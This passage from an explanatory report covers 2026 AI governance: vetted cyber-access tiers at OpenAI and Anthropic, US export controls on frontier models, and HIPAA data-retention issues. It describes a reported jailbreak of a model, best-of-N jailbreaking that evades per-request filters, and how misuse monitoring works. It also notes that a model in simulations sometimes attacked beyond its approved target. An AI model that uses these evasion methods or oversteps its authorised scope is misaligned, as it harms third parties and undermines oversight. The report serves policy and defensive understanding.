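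The second agency has nonetheless built a high-risk system, and from December 2027 it will have the duties of both its provider and its deployer. Those duties depend on how the model is used, not on whether it was fine-tuned. If the first agency used its unmodified model to rank applicants, the Act would also treat it as the provider of a high-risk system, because it would be putting a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use. As long as it uses the model only to summarise contracts, it has none of the high-risk duties.

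If the developer moved the model to a higher tier, that alone would not change either agency's duties under the AI Act. Their contracts might change, and a firm in a regulated sector might have other duties, such as those in the EU's rules on banks' technology suppliers.

### OpenAI's proposal to extend security duties

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed that governments place security duties on deployers and users of AI as well as on developers. This would go beyond both laws, because SB 53 places no duties on ordinary business users and the EU's high-risk duties depend on what a firm uses AI for. A security duty on all deployers could apply to the first staffing agency, even though it uses AI only to summarise contracts.

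There is a reasonable case for such a duty, because the customer decides which passwords, files and payment systems an AI agent can reach, and the developer may be unable to tell when an employee has granted too much access. A firm that lets an agent into its payroll system should be able to limit what the agent does there and shut it off. Privacy or sector rules already require some firms to protect such systems, but others may do so only because their contracts or insurers require it.

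The danger is that governments could make customers responsible for failures that only the developer can prevent. The California Attorney General's Office argues in its complaint that businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's research systems, and no duty on OpenAI's customers would have stopped it.

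A law of the kind OpenAI suggests would therefore have to separate the permissions a customer controls from the model's behaviour and the developer's monitoring.

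## Vetted access to advanced cyber capabilities

Some firms have already accepted security duties by contract in exchange for hacking capabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold from ordinary customers. Both companies offer their strongest models at several levels of access. Most customers get a version that refuses to build attacks. A security team can get fewer refusals if it proves who it is and what it protects, and promises to test only systems it has permission to test and to keep outsiders out of its account.

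### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added stricter levels of verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now runs the programme under the name Daybreak, with two levels, Blue and Red.

Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen ordinary customers' requests, though the model itself may still refuse. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work and that refuse much less often.

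OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore makes almost no difference for this kind of work, but OpenAI recommends it to most defenders for other jobs, including malware analysis and responding to break-ins.

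OpenAI warns approved customers on its help page that some system-level blocks may remain, although it had announced that Blue removes them.

In November, OpenAI began offering a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported that OpenAI required extra identity checks and increased monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

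### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, published 7 April 2026). Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the technology blog WaveSpeed. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted teams looser filters on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models.

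On 6 October Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes. All three include Mythos. The table's checks for Anthropic's lower two tiers come from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. In the table, a "red team" is a group that attacks an organisation, with its permission, to find weaknesses.

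| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | Identity, intended use |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced flaw research, building and testing exploits | Organisations and individuals | Separate approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Identity, paid plan |
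| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Simulated attacks on systems the team may test | Organisations only | Business verification, phishing-resistant login, controlled credentials |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attacks on high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | A small group of organisations authorised to test them | Review by Anthropic together with the US government |

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage attacks, five times each. Without approval, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, so the remaining 16 failed because of the model's own limits. The test used only attacks, which Defense Access isn't meant for, so it doesn't measure how often the filters will interrupt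 a hospital's malware analysis.

### What the customer promises

OpenAI's application form for organisations includes the contract they must accept. They may use their access only for authorised defensive work and may give it only to staff who need it. They can't share or resell it without OpenAI's written consent. If they suspect misuse, they must tell OpenAI immediately. They must also keep their application up to date, because an outdated answer can put them in breach of contract.

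The customer is responsible for everything done with its credentials. If someone uses them in breach of the contract and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply, though government bodies that can't lawfully accept this clause are exempt. Customers that get access through Amazon's cloud accept the same terms.

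Government programmes have narrower conditions. A defence contractor approved for the government version can use it to support the approved government work but not to protect its own corporate network.

OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. An applicant who fails verification can't try again or appeal, and support staff can't explain the result. OpenAI withdrew Blue from some individual users after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them how to reapply, without promising to restore their access.

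The contract does not require customers to keep logs or report the flaws they find to the software's makers, although it permits responsible disclosure. OpenAI listed monitoring among its controls in August but did not specify what it would record. It has said that it considers factors including an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but not how it weighs them.

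Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 new members would have to meet its security requirements, but it didn't list those requirements. It expected Glasswing's original partners to share information with one another as far as they could.

Anthropic is clearer about monitoring. Its verification programme requires customers to let it retain data so it can look for cyber misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers who already have zero data retention can keep it for now. Anthropic plans to let eligible firms hold the data in cloud storage they control, and would still run its automated monitoring there.

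### A hospital group applies

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to analyse malware from its email and look for flaws in a patient portal that its own programmers wrote. It may not need vetted access for the portal, because Anthropic lets ordinary customers search source code they own for flaws and OpenAI lets them ask for a security review. Malware analysis is a better reason to apply, and Blue or Defense Access should be enough. Nex Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's October announcement, lists regional hospitals among the organisations that may apply for Defense Access.

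The group chooses Blue. Someone with authority to bind the group fills in the form, describes the work and names a contact. That person then shows a government-issued identity document and gives basic details about the business. A careless answer could have serious consequences because the group can't appeal.

If the hospitals already use OpenAI's models in a patient chatbot, their security team needs a separate workspace. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* advises against enabling access in an account that also serves customers or other outsiders. After approval, the group's administrator turns on Daybreak and the particular model for one project, then creates a new access key.

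The group now needs controls to keep its promises.

| Promise | Control |
|---|---|
| Test only systems the group owns or has permission to test | A list of approved targets, written permission from outside owners, and network rules that block everything else |
| Give access only to staff who need it | Named users, phishing-resistant login, and prompt removal when someone changes jobs |
| Don't share or resell access | A separate workspace that contractors and patient-facing software can't reach |
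| Report suspected misuse immediately | Session logs, someone who reviews them, and a current contact at OpenAI |
| Keep the application accurate | A named employee who reports changes, such as a new use or a merger |

Listing the targets will take the most work. The group owns the portal, but another company may host its medical records system, and an independent clinic may share its network. The group needs permission from both before it tests their systems. If it normally hires an outside security firm, that firm can't log in with the group's credentials. The group could instead buy the service from one of OpenAI's partners, whose trained staff operate the model and give the group the results.

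OpenAI recommends that customers run the model in an isolated environment without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. The security team could therefore give the model a copy of the portal with invented patient records. OpenAI also recommends its auto-review mode, which checks actions that need extra permissions before the model carries them out.

These precautions matter because the model might move beyond the approved target on its own, as Astra sometimes did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. If it attacked the clinic's server from the hospital's account, the contract's broad wording might make the hospital pay for a mistake by OpenAI's model. The contract doesn't address that case directly, so the group's lawyers should ask about it before anyone signs.

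The group also needs another way to analyse malware, in case OpenAI suspends its access in the middle of an attack.

### Why ordinary customers don't owe these duties

The hospital group owes these duties because it accepted a contract to get the restricted capability. If it used only the ordinary model, it would still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies, but it wouldn't need a list of approved targets or owe the special indemnity. It could leave Daybreak and keep using the ordinary model.

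The duties don't depend on a Critical rating either. OpenAI began vetting customers months before it rated Astra Critical, and it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, yet it sets some of the strictest conditions. It also vets teams that want fewer blocks on Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* does not list. A firm that uses Opus 5.5 with zero data retention might therefore have to accept retention when it joins the verification programme, even though the model and its classification stay the same.

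### Who gets access first

The argument for vetting is that early access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can easily find them. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 through its own scans, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic or its partners have rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical in severity. But Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, or roughly one for every 14 flaws. Finding a flaw early protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. The partners' figures come from a survey of only 33 organisations, so they are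 a poor measure of the whole programme, though Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher.

Public agencies provide some outside evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review by two EU cyber bodies that used models from OpenAI and others. Software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software and confirmed that the resulting fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

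The main objection is that AI companies get to choose which firms gain an advantage. Axios argued in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that access to models had become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. The early membership lists support this. Glasswing's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller rivals had no way to apply. OpenAI's early participants included Bank of America, BlackRock and Citi, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

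Anthropic had reason to begin with large organisations, because a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who runs it. For most of the partners it had chosen by June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A rural hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it still has to find the flaws in its own systems.

Access widened considerably during the year. The June expansion brought Glasswing to about 200 organisations and added members in health care, power and water. The October programme let infrastructure operators of any size apply, and Anthropic aims to answer requests for its lowest tier within days. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to SecurityBrief Asia. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other help for those protecting essential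 services.

The complaint about favouring large firms is therefore weaker than it was in April, but it still has some merit. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. OpenAI's total doesn't show how many applicants it refused, and a small utility may struggle to accept an unlimited indemnity that a large bank could absorb.

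Defenders also complain about refusals after they have been approved. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that some researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's 2.0% completion rate supports their complaint for advanced work. Red would solve much of the problem, but it requires separate approval. Anthropic doesn't let individual researchers apply for its Red Team tier, however good their record.

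Anthropic reviews applicants for Specialized Access, the highest tier, together with US officials. A Spanish power company that wants to test its own grid controls with Mythos may therefore need the US government's cooperation.

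## The US government's limits on access in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice limited who could use new frontier models, though neither developer's safety framework required these limits. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

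### Eighteen days of export controls

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. From then on, the company needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

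Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable, for which they had given it only verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that probably no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases.

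*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside a much graver one from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

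Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require such a review.

The public can't tell which account of the jailbreak is right, because the government hasn't published its evaluation. Anthropic's defence is incomplete, because a demonstration on minor flaws doesn't show what more someone could do with the same technique. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, which is hard to explain if those skills were the problem. Anthropic was also in a court fight with the Pentagon, so some critics suspected the government of acting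 on a grudge.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide the next day.

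Mythos therefore became available again before Fable, although Mythos has fewer safeguards. Officials evidently cared a great deal about who used the model, as well as what it could do.

Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides couldn't agree on how serious this jailbreak was.

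### How using a model can count as an export

US export rules cover goods and technology, including information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. If a Boston firm shows controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, that counts as an export to Brazil. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

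BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter can be confidential and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

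The theory applies to ordinary customers only if using a model counts as a release of its technology. A customer in Toronto who sends Fable a question receives an answer, while the model's weights and code stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't enough to count as one. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though people can sometimes recover the source code from it.

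*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Its members presumably didn't think Commerce already had that power.

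Commerce could reply that access might eventually give away much of the technology, because a foreign rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggests Commerce could argue that a model's answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled product that their answers would help to make.

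The provision on military intelligence is also an odd basis for a worldwide restriction, because it concerns particular countries. Lutnick applied it to the paralegal in Toronto as well as to a Chinese intelligence officer.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Customers lost ordinary use of the model, where the case for control is weakest. The case is strongest for the model's weights, which customers never see. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether they were lawful.

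### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on 26 June. Instead, it offered selected partners all three models in the series: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and that officials had asked for the limited preview.

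Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback on them, and that the government approved the initial users. In its own post, OpenAI says only that it "shared" their participation with the government. Either way, a firm left off the list had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

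OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. The company didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wider release, which followed in July after the administration approved it.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was not under a legal order and could have refused. But two weeks earlier, officials had forced Anthropic's best models offline, and Sacks had publicly blamed Anthropic for refusing to cooperate. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from an advocacy group, argues that the Anthropic case was an implicit threat to every developer. OpenAI's agreement doesn't prove this, since the company also cited its own uncertainty about how people might use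 the models as a reason for a phased release.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order creates a voluntary process for "covered frontier models", though some accounts describe it as a licensing system.

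The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models belong in this class based on a classified test of their advanced cyber capabilities. A participating developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

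The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although some reports suggest they come before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so an ordinary business could wait much longer than a month. Some smaller organisations might get help sooner, because the order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

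The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. Earlier drafts may explain part of the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that one draft had a 90-day window and that an early version would have made the review mandatory.

The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the promise not to require licences. They went against the spirit of the promise but didn't break its terms. The promise limits only what its own section of the order authorises, and another section preserves the powers that departments already have by law. Lutnick claimed to be using one of those powers. A developer can therefore decline the voluntary review and still receive an export-control letter. Kessler told the House committee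 that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that the government should have a say over dangerous models. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block a release through a clear, fair process set out in law. OpenAI called for mandatory testing before release on the day of the executive order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In June the companies complained mainly that officials were making decisions without published rules and, in OpenAI's case, helping to choose its customers.

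The finished framework hasn't resolved those complaints. The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, and it briefed invited companies the next day. It planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

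The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. By then, Google had used the government's voluntary process for Gemini 4 Argon. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. Those reasons don't justify hiding how officials choose trusted partners or how long a review can take.

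### Do developers' tiers drive government action?

OpenAI rated Sol below Critical in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. The government still asked for a limited release, and OpenAI held back Terra and Luna as well. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, went on general release in September. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Commerce had no cyber tier on which to base its restrictions on Fable and Mythos.

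A Critical rating was therefore neither necessary for a government limit nor enough to keep a model off the market. Kessler said that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models, and the executive order gives the decision about covered models to the NSA without mentioning developers' ratings. The order also considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that reached Critical in biology but was poor at hacking might not count as a covered frontier model.

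The comparison between Sol and Astra has limits. By September the government had a finished framework, and it may have reviewed Astra privately before the release. OpenAI had also reserved Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a small group, and officials might have asked for more if it hadn't. A developer's tests can influence officials, who are trying to measure many of the same skills.

Even so, a model's tier is not a reliable guide to whether a firm might lose access to it. In Fable's case, the immediate cause was a reported weakness in the safeguards, followed by a dispute over whether Anthropic would withdraw the model.

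### What customers had to do

Lutnick's letter placed the licence requirement on Anthropic. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, its customers did not need to block anyone's access or seek a licence. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, a company whose own software passed requests to Fable might have had to keep foreign employees and customers from using the model, assuming Commerce's view of exports was correct.

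Law firms nevertheless advised customers to act quickly. The table compares the main steps in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* with customers' actual duties.

| Step | The law firm's advice | Legal duty during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Check nationality | Find out which foreign nationals could use the models, directly or through other software | None from the letter; a duty could arise if a restricted model stayed available |
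| Find the model | Check model names, automatic routing, backup settings and test systems | None from the letter |
| Switch models | Review data limits, promises to clients and sector rules before moving work to another model | None from the letter; contracts or sector rules may require checks |
| Review contracts | Find out whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model | None from the letter; some regulated firms have separate duties |
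| Keep records | Note when access ended and which model replaced it | None from the letter; sector rules may require records |

The advice was sensible, but more useful to some customers than others. An insurer in Lisbon would have gained little from checking nationality, because nearly all its staff are foreign nationals under US law. It urgently needed to find every piece of software that used Fable, since a claims tool set to choose the newest Claude model automatically might have switched to Fable without anyone noticing.

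An American hospital would have had more reason to check its users' nationality, in case Anthropic restored access for Americans only. Addresses and payment details wouldn't have been enough, because a nurse on a work visa may live in Ohio and use the hospital's account. The hospital would have needed immigration or employment records, and would also have had to consider contractors and software that sends requests on someone's behalf.

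Opus 4.8 was the easiest replacement, but it was less capable and could have made different mistakes, so the insurer would have had good reason to test it on old claims before using it on new ones. Banks have their own duties to plan for losing an important supplier, whatever the cause.

Customers also needed to check which model was answering them after 1 July. Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. A software team that had tested Fable in early June could therefore get answers from a different model in July, even though the export controls had ended.

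Some foreign customers may prefer a supplier whose service the US government can't cut off. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls, and the US defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use models they could run themselves, as Lawfare reported. A firm that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer withdraws the service, but must provide its own monitoring and security.

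## Health care: Anthropic's Covered Models and patient data

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it did not offer zero data retention (ZDR) for them. Under ZDR, Anthropic doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers once the model has responded. With the new models, it would keep both for 30 days. A hospital that relied on ZDR to protect patient records had to accept the new terms or stay with less capable models.

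### How Anthropic chooses its Covered Models

Anthropic defines a Covered Model as one that is substantially more capable than earlier generations in areas such as software engineering, scientific reasoning or cybersecurity, and whose abilities create elevated risk if misused. It designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The 30-day retention period is a minimum and applies on every platform that offers the models, including the big cloud services. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

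Anthropic keeps the data because some misuse shows only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't detect this pattern. An espionage campaign spread over weeks is just as hard to detect from single messages.

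Automated systems review the stored conversations by default. Anthropic's staff normally can't read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when the automated systems flag possible harm. A tamper-proof log records every time they do. The argument for storage is sound but incomplete, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic has never explained why the period is 30 days.

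Anthropic's Covered Model label is best understood as a product classification separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic writes that it may designate models that "cross capability thresholds", which sounds like the RSP, but its definition doesn't name the policy or any of its four thresholds. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the RSP's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but isn't a Covered Model. The definition also lists cybersecurity as one of the relevant abilities, and the RSP has no threshold for it. Anthropic's August Risk Report does connect the label to the RSP, which requires the report, by defending the retention rule as a safeguard.

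Anthropic's test results also make the definition hard to apply. *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the company's models on two hacking benchmarks and one protein-design benchmark. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three, by 67.6% to 61.7% on one of the hacking tests. Yet of the two, only Mythos 5.1 is a Covered Model. Perhaps Anthropic didn't consider Opus 5.5 a step up because stronger models already existed when it came out. A hospital can't predict from benchmark scores whether the next Claude model will be subject to the retention rule.

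### HIPAA and the business associate agreement

The main US medical privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its rules protect health information that can identify a patient. They apply to health insurers and most hospitals and doctors, which HIPAA calls "covered entities" (a term unrelated to Anthropic's "Covered Models"). They also apply to "business associates", the outside companies that handle patient data for covered entities.

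A hospital must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with such a company before sharing patient data with it. The BAA limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. A hospital needs a BAA even with ZDR, because the model must still receive the patient's details to answer.

HIPAA lets business associates store patient data, and companies that host medical records do so for years, so Anthropic's 30-day rule doesn't itself conflict with HIPAA. But Anthropic's BAA covers only certain set-ups, and some products qualify for coverage through ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists the combinations. In the table, Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, Cowork is its agent for office work, and the HIPAA configuration is a setting that restricts what both can do on an Enterprise plan.

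| Product and set-up | Does the BAA cover it? | Can it reach Covered Models? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes |
| HIPAA-ready API | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code or Cowork on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan, with the HIPAA configuration and standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code with ZDR | Yes | No, unless Anthropic authorises it |
| Ordinary API with ZDR | Yes | No, unless Anthropic authorises it |
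| Ordinary API with standard retention | No | Yes |
| Claude Code with standard retention but no HIPAA configuration | No | Yes |

A hospital that wants to use Fable on patient data needs one of the first three. The last two are dangerous because Fable works there but the BAA doesn't apply.

### A hospital's programmers ask for Fable 5.2

Suppose a hospital's programmers maintain the software that merges duplicate patient records. They use Claude Code through an Enterprise plan with ZDR, under Anthropic's BAA, and they often paste in error logs that contain names and test results. In November they try to switch to Fable 5.2.

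The request fails because Anthropic blocks Covered Models wherever ZDR is on. On the API, the developer gets an error message that data retention must be enabled for the organisation or workspace. If the hospital turns retention on and changes nothing else, Fable will work, but the BAA will no longer cover Claude Code. A programmer who then pastes in a real log will send patient data to a service outside the agreement.

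The hospital should replace ZDR with the HIPAA configuration. Anthropic's account team makes the configuration available, then the hospital's main administrator applies it to Claude Code and Cowork. After that, the programmers can use Fable 5.2 on patient data, and Anthropic will keep their prompts for 30 days.

They will also lose some conveniences. Anthropic's BAA covers Claude Code only in the terminal and in Anthropic's desktop app. The extensions for the code editors VS Code and JetBrains remain available, but the BAA doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover connections to other tools, including GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. Claude Code used through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud isn't covered either. Claude can't fetch web pages, and nobody can run sessions in the cloud. The hospital has to train its programmers on these limits, since the software won't always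 stop them.

The hospital may also need more than one account. If it has software that drafts discharge letters through the API, that software needs a HIPAA-ready API organisation. An API organisation is Anthropic's term for a separate customer account with its own settings. A single API organisation can't combine HIPAA readiness with ZDR, and the BAA doesn't cover Claude Code in a HIPAA-ready one. If some of the hospital's programmers use Claude Code with API keys and ZDR, they need a second API organisation. The BAA covers only the organisation that accepted it, so the hospital must check that each one has done so. It should also plan the split before it starts, because an administrator can't turn HIPAA readiness off once it is on.

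Fable may not be worth this much trouble. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding, and the hospital can keep using that model with ZDR. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. The programmers could also use invented patients in their logs. HIPAA generally requires a hospital to limit its use of patient data to the minimum necessary, and programmers seldom need a real name to fix a merge error. If their prompts contained no patient data, they could use Fable in a separate workspace with retention on, and wouldn't need the BAA to cover that work.

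### What the hospital must update under HIPAA

If the hospital goes ahead with real patient data, HIPAA's Security Rule requires it to assess the risks to electronic patient data accurately and thoroughly (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A)). The hospital presumably assumed in its existing assessment that Anthropic stored nothing. The assessment now has to cover the copy Anthropic keeps for 30 days, the possibility that Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations, and the two years for which Anthropic may keep those conversations. The rule also requires the hospital to reduce these risks to a reasonable level (164.308(a)(1)(ii)(B)), for instance by keeping patient data out of the editor extensions.

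Section 164.308(a)(8) requires a new security evaluation after operational changes that affect patient data, and moving from ZDR to 30-day storage is such a change. Under 164.316(b), the hospital must put its policies and required assessments in writing, update them when circumstances change, and keep them for six years. It should also record which organisation accepted the BAA and when, because Anthropic's coverage of some features depends on the BAA's version.

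None of these provisions mentions Covered Models. The hospital would owe the same work if it had switched to another supplier that stores prompts.

The hospital's suppliers can cause the same problem without warning. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that any software vendor could enable a model of this class overnight, before customers had assessed it. A company that transcribes consultations for the hospital is a business associate, and it needs its own BAA with Anthropic if it passes patient data to Anthropic. The hospital should ask such vendors for notice before they change models.

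On Anthropic's API, requests to these models fail until the customer turns retention on, so a hospital with a zero-retention agreement doesn't start leaving copies by accident. Forrester's statement that using one of the models "voids" such an agreement for that traffic makes the change sound more automatic than it is. Forrester also noted that the 30 days match the period in June's executive order on frontier models, but that order gives officials no access to customers' prompts.

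### Where the stored copy is

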